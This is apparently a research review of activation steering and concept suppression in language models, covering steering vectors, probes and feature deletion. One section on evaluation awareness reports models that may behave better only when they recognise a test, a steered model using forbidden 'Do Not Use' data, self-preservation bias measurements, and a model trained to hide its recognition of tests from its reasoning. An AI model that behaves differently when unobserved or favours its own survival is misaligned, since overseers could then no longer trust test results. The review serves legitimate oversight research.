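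The two methods identified almost entirely different attention heads. In each of the four models, their top fives had no heads in common and their top twenties shared at most four. Function vectors grouped by prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from multiple-choice prompts stayed in a separate group even when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors grouped mainly by task but still reflected format somewhat, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

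For the steering test, the team wrote prompts that mixed three examples of a task with two examples of English-to-French translation, then gave a new English word. Unsteered models tend to translate the word. The team added a vector for the non-translation task and measured how much more likely the right English answer became. When the task was opposites and the word was *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave a probability of 49% to *sa*, the beginning of the French *salé*, and only 2% to *sweet*. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most after steering, in percentage points.

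| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open-ended French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produced *su* and *dou*, which are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for *sweet*, when the answer should have been in English. The one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. All three concept vectors produced *sweet*.

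The broader results are similar to this single example. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost much of it when they didn't, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests that function vectors contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

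Opiełka and colleagues repeated the steering test in Spanish, with Spanish-to-English translation as the competing task. Concept vectors built from English opposites made the Spanish opposite more likely, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). The effects were weaker than in the original test, but the vectors steered the model toward Spanish words rather than English ones. Of these studies, this test comes closest to testing a vector on a translated prompt.

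Function vectors partly work across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing a single head's output on open-ended English prompts with its average output on French prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 41 points. Using the head's average output on multiple-choice prompts raised it by up to 23 points. In the other direction, outputs from open-ended prompts raised the probability by at most 2 points in multiple choice. Some of the heads with the largest effects were also in the function vectors, but none were in the concept vectors.

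### From promoting to suppressing

These studies differ in what they tried to change and which prompts they varied.

| Study | Intended change | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | More or less of a behaviour | Added instructions |
| Braun and colleagues | More of a behaviour | Prompts used to build the vector |
| Valentino and colleagues | Less of a reasoning bias | Instructions in the test prompts |
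| Christensen and colleagues | A new or different program | Descriptions and programming languages |
| Opiełka and colleagues | More of a task | Format and language of the prompts used to build the vector |

Subtracting a small multiple of a steering vector changes the logits by about as much as adding it, in the opposite direction. A vector that promotes a behaviour on a reworded prompt should therefore also reduce it on that prompt when a small multiple is subtracted. Tan and colleagues tested both addition and subtraction, but they summarised the results with a single slope, which could hide cases where a vector works well when added and poorly when subtracted.

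Their questions also had only two possible answers, so moving the model away from one moved it towards the other, whereas ordinary text allows many alternatives. Valentino and colleagues come closest to testing suppression, because they tried to reduce a bias. However, their steering may have worked partly by favouring one answer, as negative steering strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths improved it on invalid ones.

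Promoting a concept is also easier than suppressing it. A vector can make a model write about weddings under a new wording by strengthening just one way of expressing the idea, but to stop the model from writing about them, it has to weaken every expression that the new wording makes likely. Good transfer in a promotion study therefore tends to overstate how well suppression would transfer.

The gap may be wider still for projection removal. If a prompt represents a concept along one direction and the vector has a cosine of c with that direction, removing the vector's direction leaves this share of the concept:

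share left = 1 − c²

In the three-number example, suppose the first number represents *wedding* and the activation is (3, 0, 0). The vector (1, 3.6, 0) has a cosine of 0.27 with the *wedding* direction, so projecting it out leaves 93% of the concept. Subtracting three times the vector brings the *wedding* number to 0 but also moves the second number to −10.8, which could badly damage the text. Two vectors that work equally well when added may therefore be equally poor at removing a concept. For the same reason, projecting out a function vector built from open-ended prompts would leave nearly all of a perpendicular one built from multiple-choice prompts.

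Concept vectors might suit suppression better than their small effects suggest. They did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task, and Opiełka and colleagues conclude that they can strengthen a task that is already present but can't introduce one. Suppression only has to weaken something already present. But the team never subtracted the vectors, and it tested relations between words, such as opposites, rather than subjects such as weddings. The heads that produce the answer also differed from those in the concept vectors, so a model might keep producing a concept after losing its most format-independent representation of it.

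## Does suppression hold when the text so far calls for the concept?

Steering can still suppress a concept that the text calls for, but a fixed amount of steering has less effect the more strongly the text calls for it. The best evidence comes from experiments on behaviours and broad subjects rather than single words.

### Why unfinished sentences are a harder test

Continuation prompts, such as the unfinished sentences that Wang and colleagues used, leave the model less room to change the subject than open questions do. But they can make suppression look complete if the model was unlikely to produce the target word even without steering.

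Suppose a model gives *wedding* a probability of 4% after "The guests agreed that it had been a beautiful", and steering lowers the logit of *wedding* by 3 without changing any other logit. The word's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also fall by 3, and its probability falls to 0.2%. In 200 samples, *wedding* would appear about eight times without steering. With steering, about two thirds of such 200-sample tests would not produce the word at all, so a tester could easily report complete suppression.

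Adding "The bride threw her bouquet, and" to the start of the prompt raises the unsteered probability of *wedding* to 90%. The same edit lowers it to 31%, or about 62 of the 200 samples. The edit reduces the log-odds by 3 in both cases, but the first prompt's baseline was too low to reveal the edit's limits. A test of suppression therefore needs some prompts where the unsteered model nearly always writes the word.

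A model can also copy a word that is already in the text, using the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens. If someone steers only the newly generated tokens, the keys and values stored for *wedding* in the prompt don't change. Comparing prompts that contain the word with prompts that only imply it would show how much copying contributes.

### Context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how text and steering combine. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, where one starts with prior odds for a hypothesis and updates them as evidence comes in. In their account, the context supplies evidence for a concept and steering shifts the prior odds. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add up:

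log-odds of the concept = b + a·m + γNᵏ

Here b is the log-odds with no context and no steering, m is the steering strength (negative for suppression), and a is the effect per unit of strength. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ scales their effect. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

In a simplified, invented example, k is 1. The log-odds that a model writes about a wedding start at −2, each related sentence adds 1, and steering subtracts 3.

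| Related sentences | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | −3 | 5% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.8% | 3 | 95% |

The probability reaches 50% after five sentences instead of two. The vector would therefore seem to work when tested on a bare prompt, but hardly at all when tested after eight sentences. Keeping the probability at 5% would require subtracting one more unit for every further sentence, which would eventually ruin the text.

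Diminishing evidence makes suppression last longer. If k is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, even odds come after 4 sentences without steering and 25 with it. In general, the crossover comes at:

N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/k)

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt: one psychopathic, one Machiavellian, one narcissistic and two nihilistic. The prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, followed by a question about whether the model would make a certain statement. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each persona and measured the probability of the yes-or-no answer that matched the persona.

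When steered away from a persona, the model needed more examples before adopting it, as the formula predicts. The researchers fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with measured probabilities and a correlation of 0.97 with measured crossover points. Most of the held-out strengths probably lay between strengths used for fitting, so this tests predictions within that range better than predictions for stronger steering. Steering changed log-odds linearly only at moderate strengths, and it had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

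The formula describes average behaviour across many prompts, so it may be wrong about any one of them. It also treats a concept as either present or absent, but a story about a bride makes *wedding*, *marriage* and *ceremony* all more likely, and a vector may shift each by a different amount. The contexts in the experiment were examples of the behaviour itself, which may have a different effect from sentences that lead up to a word.

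Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend on the activation's component along the concept's direction, and that context makes this component larger. Enough context can therefore make up for subtracting a vector. Projection removal should in theory hold in any context, because it removes that component whatever its size, but their experiments only added and subtracted vectors.

That would require a vector that points exactly along the concept's direction. If the cosine between the two is 0.9, 19% of the component remains. In the invented example, if the component starts at zero, each sentence then adds 0.19 instead of 1, and the odds become even after about 11 sentences. Projection removal would still work for longer than the subtraction, but a long enough text would overcome it.

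### When the prompt asks for the concept

Wu and colleagues tested suppression using prompts rewritten to call for the concept. They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion. They took the concepts, such as online gambling and biochemical compounds, from AxBench, using 500 for each layer they steered in the smaller models and 100 for the larger models.

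The researchers trained one set of vectors only to make texts with the concept more likely. They trained another set with their own method, which also trains each vector to restore the ordinary response when the gated formula removes its direction. In the suppression test, however, they subtracted the vectors. They compared this with an instruction, placed before the request, to avoid anything related to the concept. Scores run from 0 to 2 on AxBench's reversed scale.

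| Model | Layer | Instruction | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, their training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

The instruction did best every time. The paper's training method helped only in the two larger models, where it narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Steering worked much better at the earlier layer in both Gemma 2 models. The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but the instruction scored almost the same on both, so a harder list is unlikely to explain the difference.

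These averages say little about how often the concept got through.

Wu and colleagues also tested cases where the user's message tried to override the suppression, by contradicting it or by giving many examples that broke it. They used 20 concepts whose presence a program can check, such as a telephone number. When the message contradicted the suppression, the ranking reversed. Their vectors scored 0.870 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.734 on Gemma 3 27B, while an instruction placed before the request scored 0.427 and 0.275. The researchers explain that a model that follows instructions better is also better at following an instruction to ignore the others.

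With many examples in the prompt, their vector did much better on Gemma 3 12B than an instruction placed before the request, and about as well as one placed after it. This fits the account of Bigelow and colleagues, because an instruction is more text for the model to weigh against the rest, whereas a vector shifts the odds without adding text. The two sets of scores can't show how much the overrides weakened the vectors, because each set used different concepts.

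### Steering the prompt or every token

Steering only the prompt can still affect the whole response, because it changes the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt's tokens and can use when processing every later token. An instruction in the prompt affects later tokens in the same way.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for only four tokens, the first two and the last two of the prompt. They used AxBench's ordinary score to measure how well these vectors add a concept. On Qwen2.5-32B, the best prompt-only vectors scored 1.102, against 0.982 for vectors that steered every token and 1.060 for an instruction. On two smaller Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors scored only slightly higher than the every-token ones.

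Every-token steering damaged other abilities far more than prompt-only steering did. Without steering, Qwen answered 97% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly. With vectors trained by the simpler of two methods, it answered 78% correctly under prompt-only steering and 7% under every-token steering. The smaller models, however, expressed the concept better overall under every-token steering. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, so editing only four tokens may not be enough to influence a smaller model after a long text.

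In another test, Bao and colleagues told the models to leave out the concept that the vectors were adding, which is the reverse of suppressing a concept that the text calls for. The instruction was least effective against full-strength vectors applied to every token, although vectors applied only to the prompt gave a better balance between withstanding the instruction and preserving general ability. If suppression works the same way, steering every token would be more likely to keep *wedding* out of a story about a bride, but also more likely to make the story worse.

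Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering only a few tokens can work without special training. They applied ordinary difference-of-means vectors to one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general ability. By contrast, Bao and colleagues report that vectors for steering every token don't simply carry over to steering the prompt alone. The tasks may explain the difference, since three of Zhu and Zhu's five were refusal, positive sentiment and politeness, where the first few words can shape the rest of the response. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed.

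Their other two tasks concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem, which comes after long reasoning. One of these is close to suppression, because the models seem to prefer boxed answers and the researchers steered them towards plain text. A brief edit at the start still influenced the final line, and on this task steering worked better than an instruction. For refusal, sentiment and politeness, however, they tested only whether steering could bring the behaviour out.

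Briefly steering a model away from *wedding* might work well when the prompt is an open question, because a response that starts on another subject tends to stay on it. It may work less well when the prompt is an unfinished story about a bride and her bouquet, because those details remain in the text after steering stops and can lead the model to use the word in any later sentence.

Comparisons like these have to tune the steering strength separately for each choice of tokens. Otherwise, they would mostly compare a weak edit with one strong enough to break the text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tested strengths of up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, but only up to 5 when steering the whole prompt and up to 3 when steering all tokens.

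### Does the effect fade over a long output?

The clearest measurements are in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026). Vitenko tried to stop Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, from repeatedly questioning its own work. He added a vector at every paragraph break to make the model continue its solution instead of checking it. He counted the paragraphs that opened with a sign of doubt, such as *Wait* or *Hmm*, in answers to 120 mathematics questions.

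| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect didn't fade within 50 paragraphs. In a similar test, steering shortened answers from about 2,160 tokens to 1,240, so the later rows probably include fewer steered answers. The steering vector was as long as the activation, which is a large edit, but a random vector of that length made almost no difference.

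Steering also worked when Vitenko started it late. On another set of questions, it cut the number of doubtful paragraphs by 89% when it began after 256 tokens and by 73% when it began after 1,024. The 73% figure takes into account the doubts the model expressed in the first 1,024 tokens, before steering began. Suppression can therefore work even when the text already contains the unwanted behaviour.

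These results show that repeated steering keeps working, but they don't show whether a single edit lasts. To test that, Vitenko ran each of 789 steered answers through the model twice, with and without the edits, keeping the text the same. The token right after an edit was typically 793 times more likely with the edit than without it. For all other tokens, the typical ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. The edits therefore had almost no influence on later tokens except through the words the model had already written.

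Zhu and Zhu couldn't tell whether the effects of their brief edits lasted through stored values or through the text itself. Vitenko's result points to the text, at least for his vector. But stored values can also carry an effect. Bao and colleagues added concepts by steering only the first two tokens of a prompt, using vectors trained to work this way. Those tokens can influence the response only through the stored values that later tokens read.

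Steering also seems to work only if the vector stays in place while the model computes a single token. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network, because the layers in between had not turned the edit into a lasting change.

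Some researchers weaken the steering as the response goes on. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes this for multi-step reasoning, where constant steering can cause problems. Zhu and Zhu tried linear and exponential decay, and neither was consistently better than stopping after one or five tokens. For suppression, weakening the steering is risky if the text keeps adding evidence for the concept, as a story about a bride would. It is less risky when the model writes all the text itself, because successful suppression at the start leaves less evidence for the concept in the text.

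Vitenko counts only English expressions of doubt, so the count can miss cases where the model checks its work without using one. On competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. When Vitenko banned the English doubt words instead of steering, the model in one example kept checking its work in Chinese.

However, steering does seem to remove more than the words. On 400 questions, banning the words at the start of paragraphs removed 88.5% of doubtful paragraphs, and steering at the same places removed 89.9%. But steering shortened the answers by 32.2%, compared with 24.8% for the ban, so the steered model probably did less actual checking.

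## When the word is gone, is the concept gone from the model too?

A model can stop writing *wedding* while its activations still represent weddings. The concept may still influence the text even when a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations, no longer detects it. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether the model writes the word, whether a probe can detect the concept, and whether the concept influences the text.

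A word's absence from the output is weak evidence that the concept is gone from the model's activations. A token ban, for example, changes only the logits, so the activations that favoured *wedding* stay the same and a probe can detect the concept just as well as before.

A concept can still influence a model after a probe fails to detect it, because a probe usually reads one direction at one layer. Suppose a model represents weddings with two numbers, each 3 when the text is about a wedding and 0 otherwise, and a probe uses only the first. Setting the first number to 0 makes the probe fail, but later layers can still use the second. A probe's success is also limited evidence of influence, since the probe may detect information that the model never uses.

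### Telling a model not to mention a white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for what remains of a concept when a model avoids naming it. They instructed models not to mention something, rather than steering them by editing activations. The title refers to psychology experiments from 1987 in which trying not to think of a white bear could make the thought more prominent.

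They built a library of 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm and privacy. For each concept, it lists aliases (*white bear*, *polar bear*, *arctic bear*), descriptions that avoid the name, and example sentences with and without the concept. Some sentences are near misses, such as one about an unnamed arctic predator. An output counts as naming the concept if it contains an alias. The library has 113 aliases, an average of fewer than seven per concept, so this test can miss other synonyms.

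The library also supplies 136 opening requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each request appeared in five versions, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Instruction added to the request | Outputs that name the concept | Average similarity to the concept | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Include the white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Don't mention the white bear | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
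| Don't mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Don't mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

The zeros are not good evidence that the instructions worked, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the banned concept from their analysis of the suppression conditions. This rule gives a rate of zero whatever the model writes. The last column shows that 33 outputs are missing under the direct ban and 28 under the indirect one. Ramnauth and Scassellati don't explain the gap, but if all of the missing outputs named the concept, the true rates would be 8.1% and 6.9%. Both bans would then have made little difference, since the model named the concept only 10.0% of the time without any instruction.

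The similarity scores measure how close each output is in meaning to the concept. In matched comparisons, outputs scored 0.012 higher under the direct ban than with no instruction (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). This effect is small (standardised size 0.23), about a tenth of the shift from asking for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret it as the banned concept leaking into the text.

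However, banning flowers brought the text 0.0115 closer to white bears than banning white bears did. Perhaps any ban changes how the model writes. The exclusion rule complicates this comparison too, because the flower condition still includes outputs that name the bear. If naming the bear adds 0.1 to an output's similarity, dropping those outputs from every condition would make the two bans almost equal and widen the gap between the bear ban and no instruction to about 0.022. If naming it adds more than that, the bear ban would have the larger effect. The published averages are not enough to settle the question.

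### Is the probe reading the instruction?

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes to recognise each concept in the model's activations. When they averaged the activations over all tokens, the probe score at layer 1 was 0.79 under the direct ban and 0.16 with no instruction. But the tokens include the words *white bear* in the ban itself, so the probe may have detected those words.

Their results at the concept's own tokens support this explanation. At layer 0, an activation contains only its own token's vector, so it can't represent whether the model should use the word or avoid it. The average score there was 0.802 for both "include" and "don't mention." At the layers reported from layer 8 onwards, "don't mention" scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than "include."

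The last token of the prompt is a better place to probe, because the model computes its first word from the activation there. At layer 3, the probe scored 0.67 under the ban, 0.39 with no instruction and 0.37 when the prompt asked for the concept. The ban may have scored highest because of its wording. In the published examples, it ends with the banned words, while the request continues with "in the description." In deeper layers, the effect of the ban faded but the score for the request stayed high, as we would expect if the model were preparing to write about bears only when asked to.

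The indirect ban never names the concept, yet probes still detected it in all three models tested (Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT). Average probe scores were between 0.46 and 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 without an instruction. Word matching can't explain this, but the probes could be detecting the meaning of the instruction, such as a description of a polar bear, whether or not the concept stays active while the model writes.

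Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their probes don't reveal what causes the output. They also didn't consistently find the strongest form of the white bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it easier to read than requesting it. *Don't Think of the White Bear*, an earlier study of instructions in nine models, instead measured the probability of the forbidden tokens. That probability rebounded most when the researchers added distracting material related in meaning, while repetition helped suppress it.

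### Probing a steered model

Steering avoids one of these problems because the prompt doesn't have to name the unwanted concept, but it creates another because it can change the activations that the probe measures. If a probe scores an activation by its dot product with a direction w, subtracting αv lowers every text's score at that layer by the same amount, α(w·v), as it does with a word's logit. The probe may then label every text as free of weddings, but the scores keep their order, and a lower cut-off would separate the texts as well as before. Subtraction therefore doesn't destroy any information at the layer where it's applied.

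Projection removal destroys information along only one direction. A probe pointing along v̂ will score 0 on every text, but a new probe trained on the edited activations may still detect the concept in other directions. To test convincingly whether the concept is gone, researchers would need to train new probes after the edit and apply them at later layers too.

### Deleting a feature tied to one word

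In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can do without a feature that responds almost entirely to one token and its variants. One such feature in GPT-2 Small responds to *triangle*, *triangles* and *triangular*.

They deleted each feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation, then measured the change in the logit of its token. They did this wherever the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text. The feature responds to a token that the model has just read, so the logit at that position mostly measures whether the model would repeat that token, and the test is less informative about a word's first appearance.

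The table shows results for seven pairings of a model with a family of sparse autoencoders. "Early" and "late" mean roughly the first and last quarters of the layers. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama, the averages give each layer equal weight.

| Model | Autoencoder family | Layers with a significant drop | Average drop, early | Average drop, late | Rank recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 71% |
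| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | – | – | 96% |

The logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 tests, but most of the drops were small. A drop of 0.26 reduces a token's weight in the softmax by 23%, and a drop of 0.76 reduces it by 53%. The median drop was often far below the average, and for Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope it was only 0.0024. Deleting one of these features alone is therefore unlikely to keep a word out of the text.

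The controls show that the drops are not just general damage. For each feature, Cho and colleagues deleted five random features of similar strength at the same positions, and the median change in the logit was about 0.001 or less. At nine layers, they also ran a harder comparison by deleting the other features whose directions were closest to the token's input vector. Deleting the single-token features had a significantly larger effect at eight of the nine layers. But at layer 1 of Llama, deleting the neighbouring features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token ones, so features that are not specific to a word can provide much of its support.

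### How a model makes up for what was removed

The recovery column shows how often a token's rank among all candidate tokens stayed within twice its old value after the deletion. A token that fell from 1,000th to 2,000th place would count as recovered. Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the layer they edited, before any later layer could affect it, so high recovery means that other features at that layer already supported the token. They measured the logit drops at the end of the model, which helps explain why Llama shows both large drops and 98% recovery.

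Recovery also depends on the autoencoder. In Gemma 3 1B, it was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. Deleting one feature removes all of the support for *wedding* if the autoencoder represents the word with that feature alone, but only a third if it splits the word equally across three features.

Later layers can restore a concept too. Attention can bring it back from earlier tokens, such as *bride* and *bouquet*, if those positions still represent it. A later layer may also predict *wedding* from the context without using the deleted feature. Removing part of a vector also makes it shorter, so the final rescaling can enlarge whatever remains, including other components that make *wedding* more likely.

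The Gemma results are compatible with this kind of repair. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in late layers reduced the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers. But across the two smaller Gemma models, early deletions disturbed subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much as late deletions did. Later layers may have repaired the early damage, or the early features may have had little to do with the final logit. Cho and colleagues didn't test which components, if any, compensated for the loss. In Llama, by contrast, early deletions had the larger effect on the final logit.

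### Steering a model away from saying that it is being tested

The best evidence on how steering affects both wording and behaviour comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If they behave better because they think they are being tested, the test misrepresents how they will behave in ordinary use. Researchers therefore steer models away from the idea of a test and check whether they behave differently.

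Steering can make these statements rare. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering reduced their rate from 17.7% to 0.8% in QwQ and from 22.9% to 6.2% in Qwen3, on prompts designed to elicit them. On a set of harmful requests, the rate fell to zero in all three models tested. The effect on behaviour was less consistent, varying in size and direction between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

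Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes steering that changed the model's behaviour as well as its wording. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the company steered with sparse autoencoder features and with contrasts such as a fictional versus a real scenario. In one test, the model could improve its results by training on user data marked "Do Not Use." It refused without steering, but when the researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

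More generally, the model tended to misbehave more in settings where it mentioned tests less often, though the trend was noisy. Anthropic suggests that an internal representation of being tested may both produce the remarks and discourage misconduct, or that writing the remark may itself discourage misconduct. In unsteered responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, so they can explain only a small part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

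The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were more mixed. Anthropic's 2026 system card describes subtracting four vectors for evaluation awareness, along with control vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving. Subtracting one of the four, which contrasted a test with a conversation, reduced remarks about testing and moderately increased misconduct in automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In three tests of an AI agent's conduct, including one that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, misconduct stayed near zero even when remarks about testing became much rarer.

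The increase in the audits doesn't prove that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic notes that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model detects attempts at misuse. Steering against the idea of a test could then also make the model worse at detecting harmful requests, much as steering against *wedding* might affect *marriage*.

In two other studies, suppressing the idea of being tested had little clear effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-30B-Thinking favoured its own survival. The rate was 33.2% without steering, 22.4% when the researchers steered towards evaluation awareness, and 27.0% when they steered away from it. Because both directions lowered the rate and the results varied a lot, the change is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language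 Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) couldn't reliably reduce remarks about testing in open models because at least 93.9% of the unsteered outputs contained none. Steering towards the idea of being tested did make such remarks more common.

### Does the model still recognise the test?

For the blackmail test, Anthropic also checked whether evaluation awareness remained in Opus 4.6's activations. The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 50 random tokens from each response. Steering nearly eliminated written remarks about testing. The oracle also detected evaluation awareness in a smaller share of responses, but that share remained fairly high.

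If the oracle is accurate, this is direct evidence that steering can remove the words while leaving some of the concept. A response counted as aware if the oracle gave a positive reading on any of the 50 tokens. If the oracle gave false positives on 2% of tokens, independently of one another, 64% of responses with no awareness would be counted as aware.

Donnelly and colleagues give further reason for caution about such readings. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, but to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers, but its reasoning identified a test question only 17% of the time. Ten probes, an activation oracle and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations.

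If the symbol does track recognition, a concept can affect the output while probes fail to find it. But the researchers built their probes and other tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests. The failure of these tools therefore doesn't show that the concept is unreadable.

A model's own remarks are also an unreliable guide to what it recognises. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 spontaneously remarked on being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%), but when the testers asked afterwards, it identified more of the tests (45.5% against 12.5%).

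## Do models represent concepts or surface tokens?

Language models appear to represent both individual words and the concepts behind them, often at different layers. How far suppression spreads therefore depends on whether a steering vector captures the word or the concept.

### What each answer predicts

Suppose someone steers a model away from *wedding* by subtracting a vector. This should lower the logits of synonyms and translations if the vector represents the concept, but not if it represents only the token. The table gives the predicted change in each logit, before the softmax redistributes the lost probability.

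| Expression | Token vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| *wedding*, about a marriage | Falls | Falls |
| *nuptials* | No change | Falls |
| *boda* (Spanish for "wedding") | No change | Falls |
| *wedding*, as in "a dish wedding sweet to sour" | Falls | No change |

The last row is as informative as the synonyms, because a very strong edit can make *nuptials* less likely simply by damaging the text. That damage would also make *wedding* less likely in its other sense.

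Real steering vectors probably mix a direction for the concept with one for the word itself. Suppose the logit of *wedding* depends equally on a concept direction c and a word direction t. The logit of *nuptials* depends on c and a word direction of its own, and all three directions are perpendicular with length 1. Subtracting the vector 0.6c + 0.8t lowers the logit of *wedding* by 1.4 and that of *nuptials* by 0.6, or 43% as much. Whether *nuptials* then becomes less likely depends on how likely *wedding* was before steering. A model that represents both the word and the concept could therefore show a partial effect on synonyms.

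### Two ways of copying a word

Models often repeat text from earlier in a prompt, partly through attention heads called induction heads. When a sequence of tokens recurs, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the token that followed it more likely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models also have heads that copy whole words.

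They looked for these heads using words and names that take several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, the word, the same string again, and the word's first token. A second version had different random tokens in its first half, so the model had nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the first version and inserted it at the same place in the second. Some heads made *ax* more likely, even though *w* comes in between, which suggests that they carry the whole word. To find heads that copy one token at a time, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

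The two groups of heads overlapped little. Concept-copying heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two groups also attended to different tokens. For example, when Llama 2 7B was about to copy *windowpane* (*window*, *p*, *ane*), the token heads attended to *window* and the concept heads to *ane*, the last token, by which point the model has read the whole word.

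Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their averages. The model had to continue lists of ten words by copying, translating or otherwise transforming them. These were the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
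| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Gets worse | Little effect |

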